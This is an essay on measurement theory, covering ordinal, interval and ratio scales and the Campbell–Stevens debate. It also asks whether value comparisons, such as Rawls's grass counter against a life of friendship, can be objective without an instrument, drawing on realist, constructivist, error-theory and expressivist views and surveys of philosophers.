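# Comparing values objectively without physical measurement, and what that means for aggregating human preferences

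## Comparing, ranking and measuring

A value comparison is a judgement that one thing, such as a life, a law or a way of spending a hospital's budget, is better than another. No instrument measures how good these things are, yet people compare them daily and often treat the result as correct or mistaken rather than as a matter of taste. Philosophers ask whether people are justified in treating it that way. Economists and political theorists ask what we must know about people's preferences before combining them into a single decision. Both groups use measurement theory, the study of how numbers represent properties of things, because much of the doubt about value begins as doubt about measurement.

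We can say that one stone is harder than another, that one stone is heavier than another, or that one life is better than another. These claims share the same grammar but rest on different evidence. A balance shows which stone is heavier and, with a set of weights, by how much. Drawing one stone across the other shows which is harder, since the harder one leaves a scratch, but not how much harder. For the two lives, we have only people's judgments. The lack of a unit does not by itself make the comparison of lives subjective, because the scratch test compares hardness objectively without one.

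### Value, preference and "objective"

Value is how good something is, which may differ from how much anyone wants it or would pay for it. A preference is one person's ranking of one option above another. Well-being is how well a life goes for the person who lives it, or how good things are for that person (Nebel 2023, *The Sum of Well-Being*). Writers use "utility" for a number that represents either a person's preferences or her well-being, so it is important to say which. A price is the amount of money a thing sells for, and willingness to pay is the most money a person would give up to get it.

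A dose of insulin may cost a few dollars. A diabetic may be willing to pay everything she owns for it, which may not be much. Her well-being depends on the dose even on a morning when she is sick of needles and would prefer to skip it.

"Objective" has three senses that are easy to confuse. A claim may be objective because it is true regardless of anyone's attitude. Diamond, for example, would be harder than talc even if everyone wished otherwise. A claim may also be objective because competent judges agree on it, or because it stays true when the scale changes. If "Monday was warmer than Tuesday" is true in Celsius, it is also true in Fahrenheit. A claim can be objective in one of these senses but not another. Competent astronomers once agreed that the sun went round the earth, which was false. If a man prefers tea to coffee, his ranking stays the same whatever numbers we assign to the two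 drinks, as long as tea gets the higher one, but the ranking concerns only his attitude.

Scientists care about the scale-free sense because, according to the encyclopedia entry *Measurement and Measurement Theory*, science has little use for observations whose truth depends on the observer's choice of scale. But Narens and Luce (1986), in *Measurement*, thought it by no means clear when this invariance is enough to make a scientific proposition meaningful. Philosophers disagree about independence of attitudes even for physical quantities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* contrasts realists, who regard measuring as estimating mind-independent properties, with operationalists and conventionalists, who hold that measurement procedures help shape what a word such as "temperature" means.

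### Three kinds of scale

The usual classification of scales comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) sorts scales by how far one can change their numbers without losing any of their uses. An admissible transformation is a change of numbers that preserves everything the scale represents. The wider the range of admissible transformations, the less information the numbers contain.

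| Scale | Admissible transformation | A statement that stays true | A statement that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal (Mohs hardness) | Any strictly increasing function, such as squaring positive numbers | Topaz (8) is harder than gypsum (2): after squaring, 64 is still more than 4 | Diamond (10) equals topaz plus gypsum (8 + 2): after squaring, 100 is not 64 + 4 |
| Interval (degrees Celsius) | Multiply by a positive number and add a constant, as in F = 1.8C + 32 | The rise from 10 to 30 is twice the rise from 30 to 40: in Fahrenheit the rises are 36 and 18 | 20 degrees is twice 10 degrees: in Fahrenheit the figures are 68 and 50 |
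| Ratio (kilograms) | Multiply by a positive number, such as 1,000 to get grams | A stone of 4 weighs twice a stone of 2: in grams, 4,000 is twice 2,000 | The two weights differ by less than 10: in grams they differ by 2,000 |

Nebel gives the example of adding the Mohs numbers of topaz and gypsum. He argues that although the numbers can be added, nothing about the hardness of the stones corresponds to the sum. The spacing of the numbers does not reflect differences in hardness either. Friedrich Mohs gave 1 to the mineral that every other mineral on his list could scratch and 10 to the one that could scratch all the rest. Reese (1943), in *Norman Campbell's Theory of Fundamental Measurement*, reports that later tests, such as measuring the depth of the scratch a diamond makes under constant pressure, found a wider interval between 9 and 10 than between 1 and 9.

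Comparing means can mislead for the same reason. If one bag holds two pieces of calcite and one of corundum (3, 3 and 9) and another holds three pieces of fluorite (4, 4 and 4), the first bag has the higher mean, 5 against 4. If the minerals are renumbered in the same order, so that calcite becomes 1, fluorite 5 and corundum 6, the second bag has the higher mean, 5 against about 2.7. The fluorite bag has the higher median under both numberings. Stevens therefore allowed medians on ordinal scales but held that, strictly, means should not be used there. He did not want to outlaw means, because psychologists often got fruitful results from them, but he urged caution about the conclusions.

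Preferences treated only as rankings are on an ordinal scale. Rizza (2025), in *Measurement theory in the context of scientific enquiry*, describes one way to put numbers on a ranking. The first item gets any positive number, say 1. The next gets a half more if the person prefers it, and half the number if she does not. An item that falls between two others gets their average, and so on. Suppose a woman likes tea best, cocoa next and coffee least. If she is offered coffee, tea and cocoa in that order, the numbers are 1, 1.5 and 1.25, with cocoa exactly halfway between the others. If she is offered tea, cocoa and coffee, the numbers are 1, 0.5 and 0.25, so the step from cocoa up to tea is twice the step from coffee up to cocoa. Her tastes are the same in both cases, so the gaps differ only because the drinks were offered in a different order. Rizza treats such numbers as a code from which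 anyone who knows how the experimenter assigned them can recover the ranking, but should not try to recover anything else.

An interval scale also allows differences to be compared, but its zero is still a convention, which limits what a sum can represent. If two vessels of water each stand at 2 degrees Celsius, Nebel explains, the number 4 is the sum of their distances from the freezing point of water, not the sum of their temperatures. Summing the quantities themselves requires a natural zero, which weight has and Celsius lacks. Whether well-being has one is disputed. Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, class counting as an absolute scale, on which no change of numbers is admissible, because counting a town's inhabitants, for example, involves no choice of unit.

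### Why rods have lengths

The strongest of the three scales in the table has a standard derivation, and it shows how much has to be true before "twice as much" means anything. Measurement theorists call it extensive measurement. The stock example uses a set of rods, one relation and one operation. Write a ≽ b when rod a is at least as long as rod b, which anyone can check by laying the two side by side. Write a ∘ b for the rod that results from laying a and b end to end; the name for this joining is concatenation. Write na for n perfect copies of a laid end to end. No numbers have entered so far except for counting. Nebel states five axioms:

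- Transitivity: if a ≽ b and b ≽ c, then a ≽ c.
- Completeness: for any two rods, a ≽ b or b ≽ a.
- Associativity: a ∘ (b ∘ c) is as long as (a ∘ b) ∘ c.
- Independence: a ≽ b if and only if a ∘ c ≽ b ∘ c, and if and only if c ∘ a ≽ c ∘ b.
- Archimedean axiom: if a is longer than b, then for any rods c and d there is some number n such that na ∘ c ≽ nb ∘ d.

Completeness means that for any two rods, either one is longer or they are equally long. Some philosophers deny that value is complete, because they think two goods may be incomparable, with neither better and the two not equally good. Independence means that adding the same rod to both sides of a comparison never changes its outcome. The Archimedean axiom rules out infinite differences. If a is one centimetre longer than b, and d is a metre longer than c, then a hundred copies of a together with c are as long as a hundred copies of b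 together with d. If d were infinitely longer than c, no number of one-centimetre advantages could make up the difference.

If the axioms hold, there is a way to give each rod a number u such that longer rods get higher numbers and

u(a ∘ b) = u(a) + u(b).

The procedure behind the proof resembles making a ruler. One chooses any rod, calls its length 1, and lays copies of it end to end. If rod a reaches past seven copies but not to eight, its length is between 7 and 8. If ten copies of a, laid beside the row of unit rods, reach past 73 units but not to 74, the length of a is between 7.3 and 7.4. A hundred copies would give another decimal place. Every step depends on an axiom. The Archimedean axiom ensures that the row of units eventually extends past the rod. Completeness ensures that each comparison has a result, and transitivity ensures that the results do not contradict one another. Associativity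 means that the grouping of the copies makes no difference, and independence allows one to swap a rod for an equal one anywhere in the row.

The only free choice was the unit. Someone who starts with a different rod gets numbers that differ from the first set by a constant factor, which makes the scale a ratio scale. No other change preserves the equation. For example, rods of length 2 and 3 make a rod of length 5 when joined. If we add 10 to every number, the two rods become 12 and 13, but the joined rod becomes 15 instead of their sum, 25. Zero also has a physical meaning, since an object has zero length if joining it to any rod leaves that rod's length unchanged.

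Narens and Luce trace the theory to Hermann von Helmholtz, who published a version in 1887, and the mathematician Otto Hölder, who improved it in 1901. The same structure applies to weight, with two stones in one pan of a balance taking the place of two rods laid end to end. We can therefore say how many times heavier one stone is than another. The scratch test doesn't let us say how many times harder one stone is than another, because gluing topaz to gypsum does not produce a stone that scratches like diamond.

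### The committee on sensation

By the 1920s some physicists and philosophers regarded concatenation as the mark of all genuine measurement, while psychologists were publishing scales of loudness and brightness. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee of physicists and psychologists, later called the Ferguson committee, to report on whether quantitative estimates of sensory events were possible. The members could not agree. They published an interim report in 1938 and asked for more time. In their final report, in 1940, they argued over a single case, the sone scale, with which Stevens and Hallowell Davis had tried to measure how loud a tone sounds to a listener rather than its physical energy.

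Stevens quotes one member as saying that any law relating the intensity of a sensation to the intensity of its stimulus is "not merely false but is in fact meaningless" until someone gives a meaning to the addition of sensations. That is hard to do. Experimenters can combine two sounds, but Luce and Suppes point out that this only recovers the physical measure, which corresponds poorly to listeners' judgements that one tone is half as loud as another.

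Norman Campbell was the chief theorist on the physicists' side. Luce and Suppes reduce his argument to three propositions. He held that measurement requires some form of quantification that experiment can confirm or refute, that the only known form comes from concatenation that obeys the axioms of extensive measurement, and that psychology has no concatenation of its own. If all three are true, psychologists do not measure anything. J. Guild, whom Reese describes as the most extreme of the critics, added that calling their work measurement "merely debases the coinage of verbal intercourse".

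Temperature was an awkward case for this position, because combining two glasses of water at 20 degrees does not make water at 40. Campbell could account for some quantities that don't add by calling them derived. Density, for example, is derived from mass and volume, which do add. Guild accepted that temperature was not measurable "in the true sense of the term", but he allowed that it became measurable in the ordinary broad sense once physicists had chosen a convention, such as counting equal expansions of mercury as equal rises in temperature. Psychologists must have thought this more lenient than the standard applied to their own measurements.

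The committee's dispute depended on whether adding two things meant physically putting them together. Reese also argued that physical juxtaposition is neither sufficient for addition nor always necessary. If one rod rests on two supports and another hangs beneath it, the rods are together, but the length of the arrangement is not the sum of their lengths. Conversely, a person can add the number of beans in a heap in New York to the number in a heap in London without moving either. The operation only has to obey the laws of addition. Reese suspected that the physicists had generalised from the operations that happened to work for length and weight.

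Accounts of the outcome differ somewhat. Stevens recalled that the 19 members ended with the views they had started with, which were spread between two extremes. Narens and Luce say that a majority declared fundamental measurement in psychology impossible. The report itself was less final, at least in the passage Reese quotes. There, some members, perhaps all, admit that new facts might change their opinion, though they did not expect the experimental methods then in general use to supply them.

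Stevens replied in 1946 that measurement is the assignment of numerals to objects or events according to rules, and that different rules yield different kinds of scale. On this view, the useful question is which transformations a scale admits, and addition loses its special status. He even claimed that, with three suitably built balances, one could make a full set of standard weights without ever placing two weights in the same pan, though he left out the procedure as too long to describe. He thought the sone scale deserved to count as a ratio scale because observers had judged the ratios of loudness between pairs of tones.

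Stevens was defending his own work, and the defence was only partly successful. His definition is so permissive that it covers a clerk who numbers lives by the alphabetical order of people's surnames, although those numbers carry no information about how well the lives go. Narens and Luce credit Stevens with recognising the importance of scale type more than anyone else at the time, but they object that instructing people to judge ratios does not establish a ratio scale. Someone has to state what conditions the judgements must meet for ratios of the numbers to have a meaning, and then check that the judgements meet them. A person told to say how many times better one holiday was than another will usually produce a figure, but someone would still have to test whether that figure behaves like a ratio.

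### Amounts without physical addition

Theorists after 1950 agreed with Campbell that a scale must rest on empirical laws, but also with Stevens that such laws could come from sources other than concatenation. Luce and Suppes, who helped build the theory, judge that the physicists were right to think the classical models mostly didn't suit psychology, but wrong to infer that sound psychological measurement was impossible.

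One method has a judge compare differences by saying whether the step from x to y is at least as great as the step from u to v. Steps can be joined end to end, unlike the things they connect. If joining steps preserves their order, a version of the argument about rods applies to them and gives an interval scale.

Gambles provide another way to construct an interval scale. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern considered a person who ranks lotteries over outcomes as well as the outcomes themselves. Suppose she prefers A to B and B to C, and is indifferent between B for certain and a lottery with a 70 per cent chance of A and a 30 per cent chance of C. If we set the utility of C at 0 and that of A at 1, the utility of B is 0.7, provided that her preferences among lotteries satisfy the axioms. This is an interval scale because the choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. The scale represents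 her preferences, and it would take a separate argument to show that it also measures her well-being.

A third method, conjoint measurement, derives amounts from trade-offs. Gérard Debreu developed it in 1960, and R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey developed it independently in 1964. Luce and Suppes thought it perhaps did more than any other development to persuade psychologists that fundamental measurement didn't require concatenation. Narens and Luce mention an animal that chooses between quantities of food available after different delays. Such an animal might be indifferent between one pellet after ten seconds and two pellets after twenty, and also between two pellets after ten seconds and four after twenty. The one extra pellet in the first case and the two extra pellets in the second then make up for the same additional wait, so the animal values the two increases equally. The method compares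 the increases by the wait they offset, without adding one satisfaction to another.

The method works only if the choices are consistent. The animal's ranking of quantities must not depend on the delay at which the experimenter offers them, and certain common terms must cancel, as they do in an equation. Real subjects can break such rules. Luce and Suppes describe the later research on expected utility as a long exchange in which psychologists devised experiments that cast doubt on the axioms and theorists revised the theory to fit. The possibility of failure is a merit, and the measurement of length shares it, because rods might also have violated the axioms of length.

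### Hardness without a unit

A comparison can be objective without a unit. The scratch test orders minerals by hardness but provides no unit, so sums and averages of Mohs numbers are not meaningful. Yet "diamond is harder than talc" is objective in all three senses. It does not depend on anyone's attitude, competent testers agree on it, and it stays true under every increasing transformation of the Mohs numbers.

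Campbell denied that hardness, when defined by which minerals scratch which, is a magnitude at all. He pointed out that some minerals cannot scratch each other and yet differ in their power to scratch a third. If "equally hard" means that neither mineral scratches the other, then two minerals can be equally hard without being interchangeable. This is a real problem, but it concerns ties. A stricter test of equality, which also required two minerals to behave alike against every third one, would detect the difference he had in mind, and his examples cast no doubt on the claim that diamond is harder than talc. They do show that whether a relation orders things consistently has to be tested. Mohs assumed that scratching ordered all minerals consistently, and it did not.

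The scratch test gives only an order of hardness, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science* records that the Brinell, Vickers and Knoop methods allow ratio scales. Before anyone had built the machines for those methods, a person with only a box of minerals could already tell correctly that diamond was harder than talc. This holds even if, as someone could object, the comparison was objective because a measurable quantity lay behind it.

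We still have no test for comparing lives that is like Mohs's scratch test for hardness, whose result does not depend on what anyone hopes or admires. Loudness is a closer parallel than hardness because its order comes from listeners' judgements, and Luce and Suppes place it beside mass as an attribute whose order numbers can represent. But listeners judge how tones sound to them, and people's judgements about lives may likewise reveal only how those lives strike them. Even if someone ranked a hundred lives consistently, in an order that every increasing transformation would preserve, the ranking might still be a record of her taste.

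## What could make a comparison of value objective

Suppose the person who ranked a hundred lives wants to show that her ranking is more than a record of her taste. A sceptic may tell her that she can't, because nobody can measure how good a life is. People often rely on this argument but seldom write it out. It has three premises and a conclusion:

- A comparison is objective only if something other than the judge's own reaction settles it.
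- Only measurement can settle a comparison in that way.
- Nobody can measure how good things are.
- So no comparison of value is objective.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject at least one of them. Jeremy Bentham would have denied that goodness can't be measured, since he thought goodness was pleasure and that pleasures had intensity and duration. But the argument depends most on the premise that only measurement can settle a comparison. Without that premise, the lack of an instrument for measuring goodness would be no more troubling than the lack of one for detecting whether two animals belong to the same species.

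Agazzi, in *Is Scientific Objectivity Possible Without Measurements?*, traces that premise to Galileo. Galileo thought that qualities such as shape, number and weight belonged to objects themselves, while qualities such as colour and smell would vanish along with the animals that perceive them. The later success of physics made measurement look like the only escape from private impressions. Agazzi thinks this history explains the prestige of measurement but doesn't justify it. His impression of the green of a blade of grass is richer than any figure for its wavelength, but other people can check only the wavelength. He argues that the shared procedure makes the result public, and that the number is secondary. Some shared procedures need no unit at all. Chemists use litmus paper to tell whether a liquid is acidic, and biologists put two animals in the same species if they can produce fertile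 offspring.

These examples refute the premise as it stands, but the sceptic can repair it. She can say that only a procedure open to everyone settles a comparison, and that no such procedure exists for goodness. We could invent a test, for example by calling the longer of two lives better. Anyone could then check the comparison using dates of birth and death, but a long life may be a bad one, so the test would measure length rather than goodness.

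Agazzi describes a similar drawback in physics. Olive oil seems denser than water because it is thick, yet it floats. Physicists chose to define density as mass per unit of volume and kept the idea of thickness under another name, viscosity. If they had ranked liquids by how strongly each one bends light, alcohol would have come out denser than water, although it is lighter. Agazzi warns that researchers in younger sciences may keep whichever aspect of a concept is easiest to measure and forget the others. He mentions intelligence and economic development, where two criteria may rank the same pair in opposite orders.

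The repaired premise also conflates two senses of "objective". A comparison can be objective in the sense that it is true independently of anyone's attitude, so one life may be better than another even if nobody has a procedure for finding out which. "Objective" can also mean that competent judges agree. A shared procedure is one cause of such agreement, and there may be others. Harsanyi (2018), in *Value Judgements*, notes that an expert chef may claim some objective validity for his judgements about food because other experts would tend to agree with him, and treats the amount of agreement as an empirical question.

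If no procedure settles which of two lives is better, anyone who thinks the comparison is objective still has to explain what would make it correct.

### Could the grass counter be wrong?

John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), imagined an intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. Suppose this man knows perfectly well what a life of counting grass and a life of friendship would each be like, and judges the life of counting grass to be better. Whether he could be mistaken depends on what "better" means and on what, if anything, makes such a judgement true.

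In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore held that goodness is a simple, indefinable property, distinct from natural properties such as pleasantness. Someone who knows that an experience is pleasant can still sensibly ask whether it is good, so Moore concluded that being good and being pleasant are different things. Critics reply that people could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, even though it is. Naturalist realists hold that goodness is a property science can study, such as being what people would want if they were fully informed. If they are right, someone might one day measure it.

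Moore advised comparing two things by considering each as if it existed alone. He imagined a beautiful world and a heap of filth, neither of which anyone would ever see, and thought it better that the beautiful world exist. On this view, everyone could agree on a ranking and still be wrong. Moore ranked personal affection and the enjoyment of beauty highest, well above anything in the grass counter's life.

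Moore also held that the value of a whole may differ from the sum of the values of its parts. He thought that a beautiful object nobody sees has little value, as does bare consciousness, but that awareness of a beautiful object has a great deal. If he was right, goodness doesn't add up the way the lengths of rods do, even though he thought it was as independent of our opinions as length is.

Critics usually complain that Moore's property is mysterious. Maxwell (1999), in *Are There Objective Values?*, asks on the sceptic's behalf whether value is an invisible fluid that chemists might one day distil, and why anyone should care about things soaked in it. Maxwell is a realist himself, but he compares value to features we perceive, such as colours and textures.

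Franz Brentano instead based comparisons of value on attitudes. In *The Origin of Our Knowledge of Right and Wrong* (1889), he held that love and hate, like beliefs, can be correct or incorrect, and that A is better than B if it is correct to prefer A to B for its own sake. He did not mean that the better thing deserves a more intense love. He ridiculed the idea that the pleasure of a good cigar, multiplied by 127, might exactly equal the pleasure of a Beethoven symphony. For Brentano, the comparison is basic and does not depend on amounts of value, much as the scratch test ranks minerals by hardness without a unit.

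Brentano thought that we experience some preferences as correct, just as we find some judgements self-evident. If another species loved error for its own sake and hated insight, he would call its love and hate incorrect. By the same reasoning, the grass counter could be mistaken even if he never changed his mind. This account is weak when the grass counter also experiences his preference as correct. Brentano can say that either the grass counter or the person who disagrees with him is wrong, but neither of them can show the other who it is.

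T. M. Scanlon explained value in terms of reasons rather than correct attitudes. According to *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), to be valuable is to have other properties that give people reasons to choose, protect or admire the valuable thing. A friend's loyalty and company give us reasons to keep up the friendship, and its being valuable adds no further reason. Applied to comparisons, this means a life of friendship is better than a life of counting grass if its features give us more reason to want it. The grass counter is mistaken if he has that reason and doesn't see it. In *Being Realistic about Reasons* (2014), Scanlon argued that claims about reasons, like claims about numbers, can be true without any strange objects to make them true.

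The best-known difficulty for Scanlon involves a demon who will torture everyone unless they admire him. People then have a strong reason to admire the demon, although he isn't admirable. Similarly, a billionaire could pay people to prefer the life of counting grass, which would give them a reason to prefer it without making it any better. Brentano can say that such a preference would be useful but incorrect. Scanlon has to say which reasons count, and philosophers still argue over whether anyone can do so without relying on the idea of value that his account is meant to explain.

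Constructivists hold that a comparison is correct when it follows from the standpoint of someone who already values things. In Sharon Street's version, the standpoint is the person's own. The grass counter is mistaken if he has overlooked how much he also cares about company, but not if all his values fit together and he has his facts right. Street accepts the same verdict about an imagined Caligula who enjoys torturing people and whose values are perfectly coherent. Christine Korsgaard, who follows Kant, tries to avoid that result by arguing that anyone who values anything is committed to valuing humanity, in other people as well as in herself. If her argument succeeds, some comparisons are correct from every standpoint, and Caligula is mistaken by the standard of his own values.

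Constructivists like Street face a question that Sodoma (2023) raises about relativists, who hold that conflicting moral systems may each be correct in its own context. When we meet someone who disagrees with us about morality, we seem to have a reason to reconsider. Philosophers often explain this by supposing that someone is mistaken. Relativists cannot explain every moral disagreement this way, because they think conflicting systems can each be correct. They need another explanation of why the grass counter should think again after talking to us.

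In *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), J. L. Mackie argued that people who make moral judgements mean to claim something objective. Harsanyi describes the same intention when he says that in calling Hitler's murders an outrage, he means that anyone who defended them would be wrong. He doesn't mean that anyone who dislikes a dish he likes is wrong. Mackie held that such moral claims are false because there are no objective values. He thought objective values would be unlike anything else we know of, because merely recognising them would have to move people to act, and we would need a special faculty to detect them. On this view, called the error theory, neither counting grass nor friendship is objectively better than the other, and the two are not objectively equal either.

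Mackie accepted that comparisons of value can be objective relative to a standard. Once the judges at a sheepdog trial have settled what they are looking for, it is a matter of fact which dog did better, and the judges can get it wrong. He denied only that anything objective obliges people to adopt one standard instead of another.

Expressivists agree that there are no such facts but deny that ordinary speakers try to report any. In *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), A. J. Ayer held that moral judgements express feelings and are neither true nor false. If "better" merely expresses a preference, the grass counter can be wrong about what his life will be like but not about how good it will be.

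Simon Blackburn has tried to show that expressivists can talk about mistakes as well as anyone. He suggests that when a woman says her ranking of two lives may be wrong, she expresses the thought that she might give it up if she became better informed, more sensitive or more consistent, and that she would count these changes as improvements. She can also call the grass counter mistaken, though she relies on her own attitudes to do so. Andy Egan objected in 2007 that this leaves an odd asymmetry. The woman can suppose that someone else's ranking is wrong even though no change he counts as an improvement would lead him to give it up, but she cannot suppose the same about her own.

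Expressivism also faces a problem about logic that goes back to Peter Geach. Someone can accept that "better than" is transitive, as "longer than" is, without having any feelings about the things compared. An expressivist has to explain what transitivity means for attitudes, given that people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Maxwell's best example against subjectivists is the music of J. S. Bach. Many of Bach's contemporaries heard dry exercises where later listeners hear compassion and joy. Maxwell says that the later listeners learned something about the music, whereas a relativist can say only that tastes changed. The example is a stronger objection to Ayer than to Blackburn, who can sincerely call the change an improvement. But Blackburn can't say, as Maxwell does, that the music always had its value, independently of anyone's sensibility.

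### Evidence without a meter

People also compare things other than value without an instrument. A doctor judges that a rash fits measles better than scarlet fever, and a jury judges that the evidence supports guilt more strongly than innocence. Most of us think such judgements can be mistaken.

Hilary Putnam gave the example of Alfred North Whitehead's 1922 theory of gravitation, which agreed with Einstein's about the known phenomena, including the bending of starlight and the orbit of Mercury. Physicists relied on judgements of simplicity, coherence and plausibility to accept Einstein's theory and reject Whitehead's, some fifty years before anyone thought of an observation that could decide between them. If the lack of a measurement made those judgements matters of taste, part of physics would be a matter of taste.

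The sceptic can reply that we often do measure how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, but have no similar measure for lives. Suppose a medical test is positive for 90 per cent of people who have a disease and for 10 per cent of people who don't. A positive result is then nine times as likely if the patient has the disease, and statisticians use this figure, the likelihood ratio, to measure how far the result favours one hypothesis over the other. But this reply fails for the choice between Einstein's and Whitehead's theories of gravity. Where the two theories predicted the same observations, the ratio was 1, so the observations favoured neither. Physicists preferred Einstein's theory because it seemed more plausible to begin with, and they had no instrument to measure that plausibility.

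A better reply is that an observation did eventually count against Whitehead. Observation could have shown the physicists' judgement to be wrong, while nobody knows what observation would refute the grass counter. Physicists still disagree about a great deal. Brothers Judd Blog's *A Choice of Ideologies* (2026) reproduces part of a Gizmodo report on a large survey of physicists, in which barely more than 50 per cent supported cosmic inflation, the theory that the early universe expanded extremely fast. Several other ideas often presented to the public as the standard view fell well short of a majority. Few people conclude that there is no fact about what happened in the early universe, partly because they can imagine telescopes that would help.

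A bolder sceptic may say that comparisons of evidence aren't objective either. Mackie thought his opponents' best reply was to find "companions in guilt", respectable ideas that are as hard to fit into an empirical picture of the world as value is. He believed that most of them could be explained in empirical terms, and was ready to give up any that could not. But a sceptic who gives up evidential support can no longer say that the evidence supports her view better than her opponents'. Jonas Olson, in *Moral Error Theory* (2014), answers that an error theory may be true whether or not anyone has a reason, in the sense he rejects, to believe it. That is consistent, but a sceptic who gives this answer cannot tell others that they ought to be persuaded.

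The comparison with evidence is enough to defeat the argument from measurement, because physicists made a judgement that could be right or wrong when they had nothing to measure. It is less useful for showing that the grass counter is wrong, since time and better telescopes are unlikely to settle his case.

### Deciding what to measure

Some people turn the sceptic's argument around and claim that judgements of value have an authority that physical measurement lacks. A thermometer can show that a child's temperature is 39.5 degrees, but that figure alone does not make the fever bad or worth waking a doctor for. Someone has to judge that. Someone also had to decide beforehand that body temperature was worth measuring and that the number of freckles on the child's arm was not.

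The best-known defence of this idea is Putnam's *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002). Putnam accepted distinguishing facts from values for particular purposes, but he objected to dividing all statements into two classes and treating only the factual ones as open to rational argument. He thought this was what economists did when they followed Lionel Robbins, who denied that science could compare different people's satisfactions. Putnam argued that scientists must judge what is simple, coherent or reasonable when they choose between theories. Many ordinary words also describe and evaluate at once. A historian who calls an emperor cruel tells us something about what the emperor did, but a reader who saw nothing bad in cruelty would struggle to know which other emperors to call cruel.

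Critics object that a preference for simple theories is very different from a preference for friendship. Putnam accepted that scientific and ethical values differ, but argued that if judgements of simplicity can be reasonable or unreasonable, nobody can dismiss ethical judgements merely because they are judgements of value. That removes one general objection, but it doesn't show that any particular ranking of lives is correct.

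The thermometer example shows only that measurement cannot replace evaluation, since no number of readings can settle whether a hospital should care more about pain or about mobility. It does not follow that evaluations are more certain than the measurements they guide. A nurse may take a child's temperature because children's health matters, but that importance has no effect on the height of the mercury, and she may be sure of the reading while unsure what to do about it.

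We have some reason to doubt our confident reactions to thought experiments such as Moore's two worlds and the grass counter. Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, note that all kinds of irrelevant factors influence people's intuitive judgements about such cases. They ran a large online study to see how far this was true of moral philosophers, and regarded the question of philosophers' expertise as "anything but settled". According to *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise*, which draws on answers from 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries, the vast majority believe that moral expertise exists and that philosophical training helps people acquire it. But philosophers are not neutral judges of their own expertise, and they disagree about what moral expertise consists in.

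Maxwell goes further, arguing that if value is objective, we should be less certain of our judgments about it. If things have value whether or not anyone notices, we should expect to be wrong about it often, as people have been about the physical world. He calls this view conjectural objectivism and contrasts it with that of Victorians who were certain that Victorian England had the correct values. He thinks their mistake was dogmatism, and that the relativists who reacted against them should have rejected that instead of objectivity.

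### Disagreement and convergence

Many sceptics rely less on the lack of an instrument than on what seems to be endless disagreement about value. The National Humanities Center's *Moral Skepticism and Moral Disagreement* finds this argument in Friedrich Nietzsche, Charles Stevenson and Mackie, and notes that sceptics usually support it with anthropologists' reports. Disagreement alone proves little, since astronomers once disagreed about whether the earth moved, which is a question of fact. Mackie therefore argued from the best explanation of the disagreement. He suggested that people approve of monogamy because they live in monogamous societies, not the other way round. If people's way of life explains their moral beliefs, we don't need moral facts to explain those beliefs.

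The reply is that a good deal of moral disagreement comes from different beliefs about ordinary facts, or from applying the same principle in different circumstances. Two people who both want to reduce suffering may disagree about a drug because they disagree about its side effects. Derek Parfit went further in *On What Matters* (2011), claiming that people would largely agree about what matters if they all knew the relevant facts, used the same concepts, understood the arguments and were free of distorting influences. But no one has ever fully met these conditions, and we may be tempted to call an influence distorting because it leads people to disagree with us.

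Another version of the argument concerns knowledge. If two equally able people have the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions, neither seems entitled to be confident. The number of people on each side also matters. If ten friends work out a tip and nine get the same figure, they will reasonably assume that the tenth made a mistake, but if they split five and five, they should redo the calculation.

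Mark Boespflug surveyed ethicists in two studies, reported on the web page *ethics data*. He recruited the first group through philosophy blogs and analysed the answers of 364 philosophers, most of whom specialised or claimed competence in ethics. For the second, he approached 136 ethicists at randomly chosen American departments, and 48 took part. Respondents agreed more widely than one would expect from the argument from disagreement. Of those in the first study who took a side, 91 per cent thought that abortion should be legal in the first three months of pregnancy. Everyone in the second study thought chattel slavery immoral. But opinion was almost evenly divided on abortion in the last three months and on which general theory of ethics is right.

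The ethicists may have agreed because they shared a political outlook, since liberals outnumbered conservatives by about ten to one. Boespflug answers that conservative ethicists often departed from the positions expected of conservatives, and most of those in the first study did accept background checks for gun sales. But only 11 per cent of conservatives in that study wanted abortion to be legal in the first three months, compared with 91 per cent of all the ethicists who took a side. In the second study 75 per cent of conservatives did, but its figures for conservatives are almost all multiples of 25 per cent, which suggests there were only about four of them. So on some of the most disputed issues, the agreement may depend a lot on who becomes an ethicist.

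Philosophers also disagree about whether there are moral facts. The 2020 PhilPapers survey received complete responses from 1,785 of the 7,685 philosophers contacted. PhilPeople's *Survey Results* show that 62 per cent of the 1,719 who answered the question about moral realism accepted or leaned towards it, while 26 per cent favoured anti-realism. In the 2009 survey, 56 per cent accepted or leaned towards realism, but the organisers warn against comparing the two figures directly because the surveys covered different populations.

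| Position on morality | Accept or lean towards it |
|---|---|
| Naturalist realism | 32% |
| Non-naturalism (Moore's view) | 27% |
| Constructivism | 21% |
| Expressivism | 11% |
| Error theory (Mackie's view) | 5% |

These figures are a problem for sceptics who argue from disagreement. If disagreement among able philosophers is a reason to give up a view, it is also a reason to give up scepticism about moral facts, which is a minority view among them. But the majority gives realism little support, because fewer than a quarter of those approached completed the survey, and those who favour realism disagree about what a moral fact would be. There was also no majority for objectivity about aesthetic value, which 44 per cent of PhilPeople's respondents favoured calling objective and 41 per cent subjective. Someone who compares two whole lives may well be relying on both moral and aesthetic judgements.

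## Things that may not be comparable in value

Most people can easily rank a life of friendship above a life of counting grass. Two good lives, such as a nun's and an explorer's, are harder to rank. Someone may think about them for years, conclude that neither is better, and still not believe that they are exactly equal. If she is right, some lives cannot be ranked as better, worse or equal, so completeness is false of value.

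Completeness is easy to accept for rods because only their length matters. But lives can be good in different ways, and one may have more achievement while another has more friendship. Saying which life is better overall requires weighing achievement against friendship, and there may be no correct way to do that.

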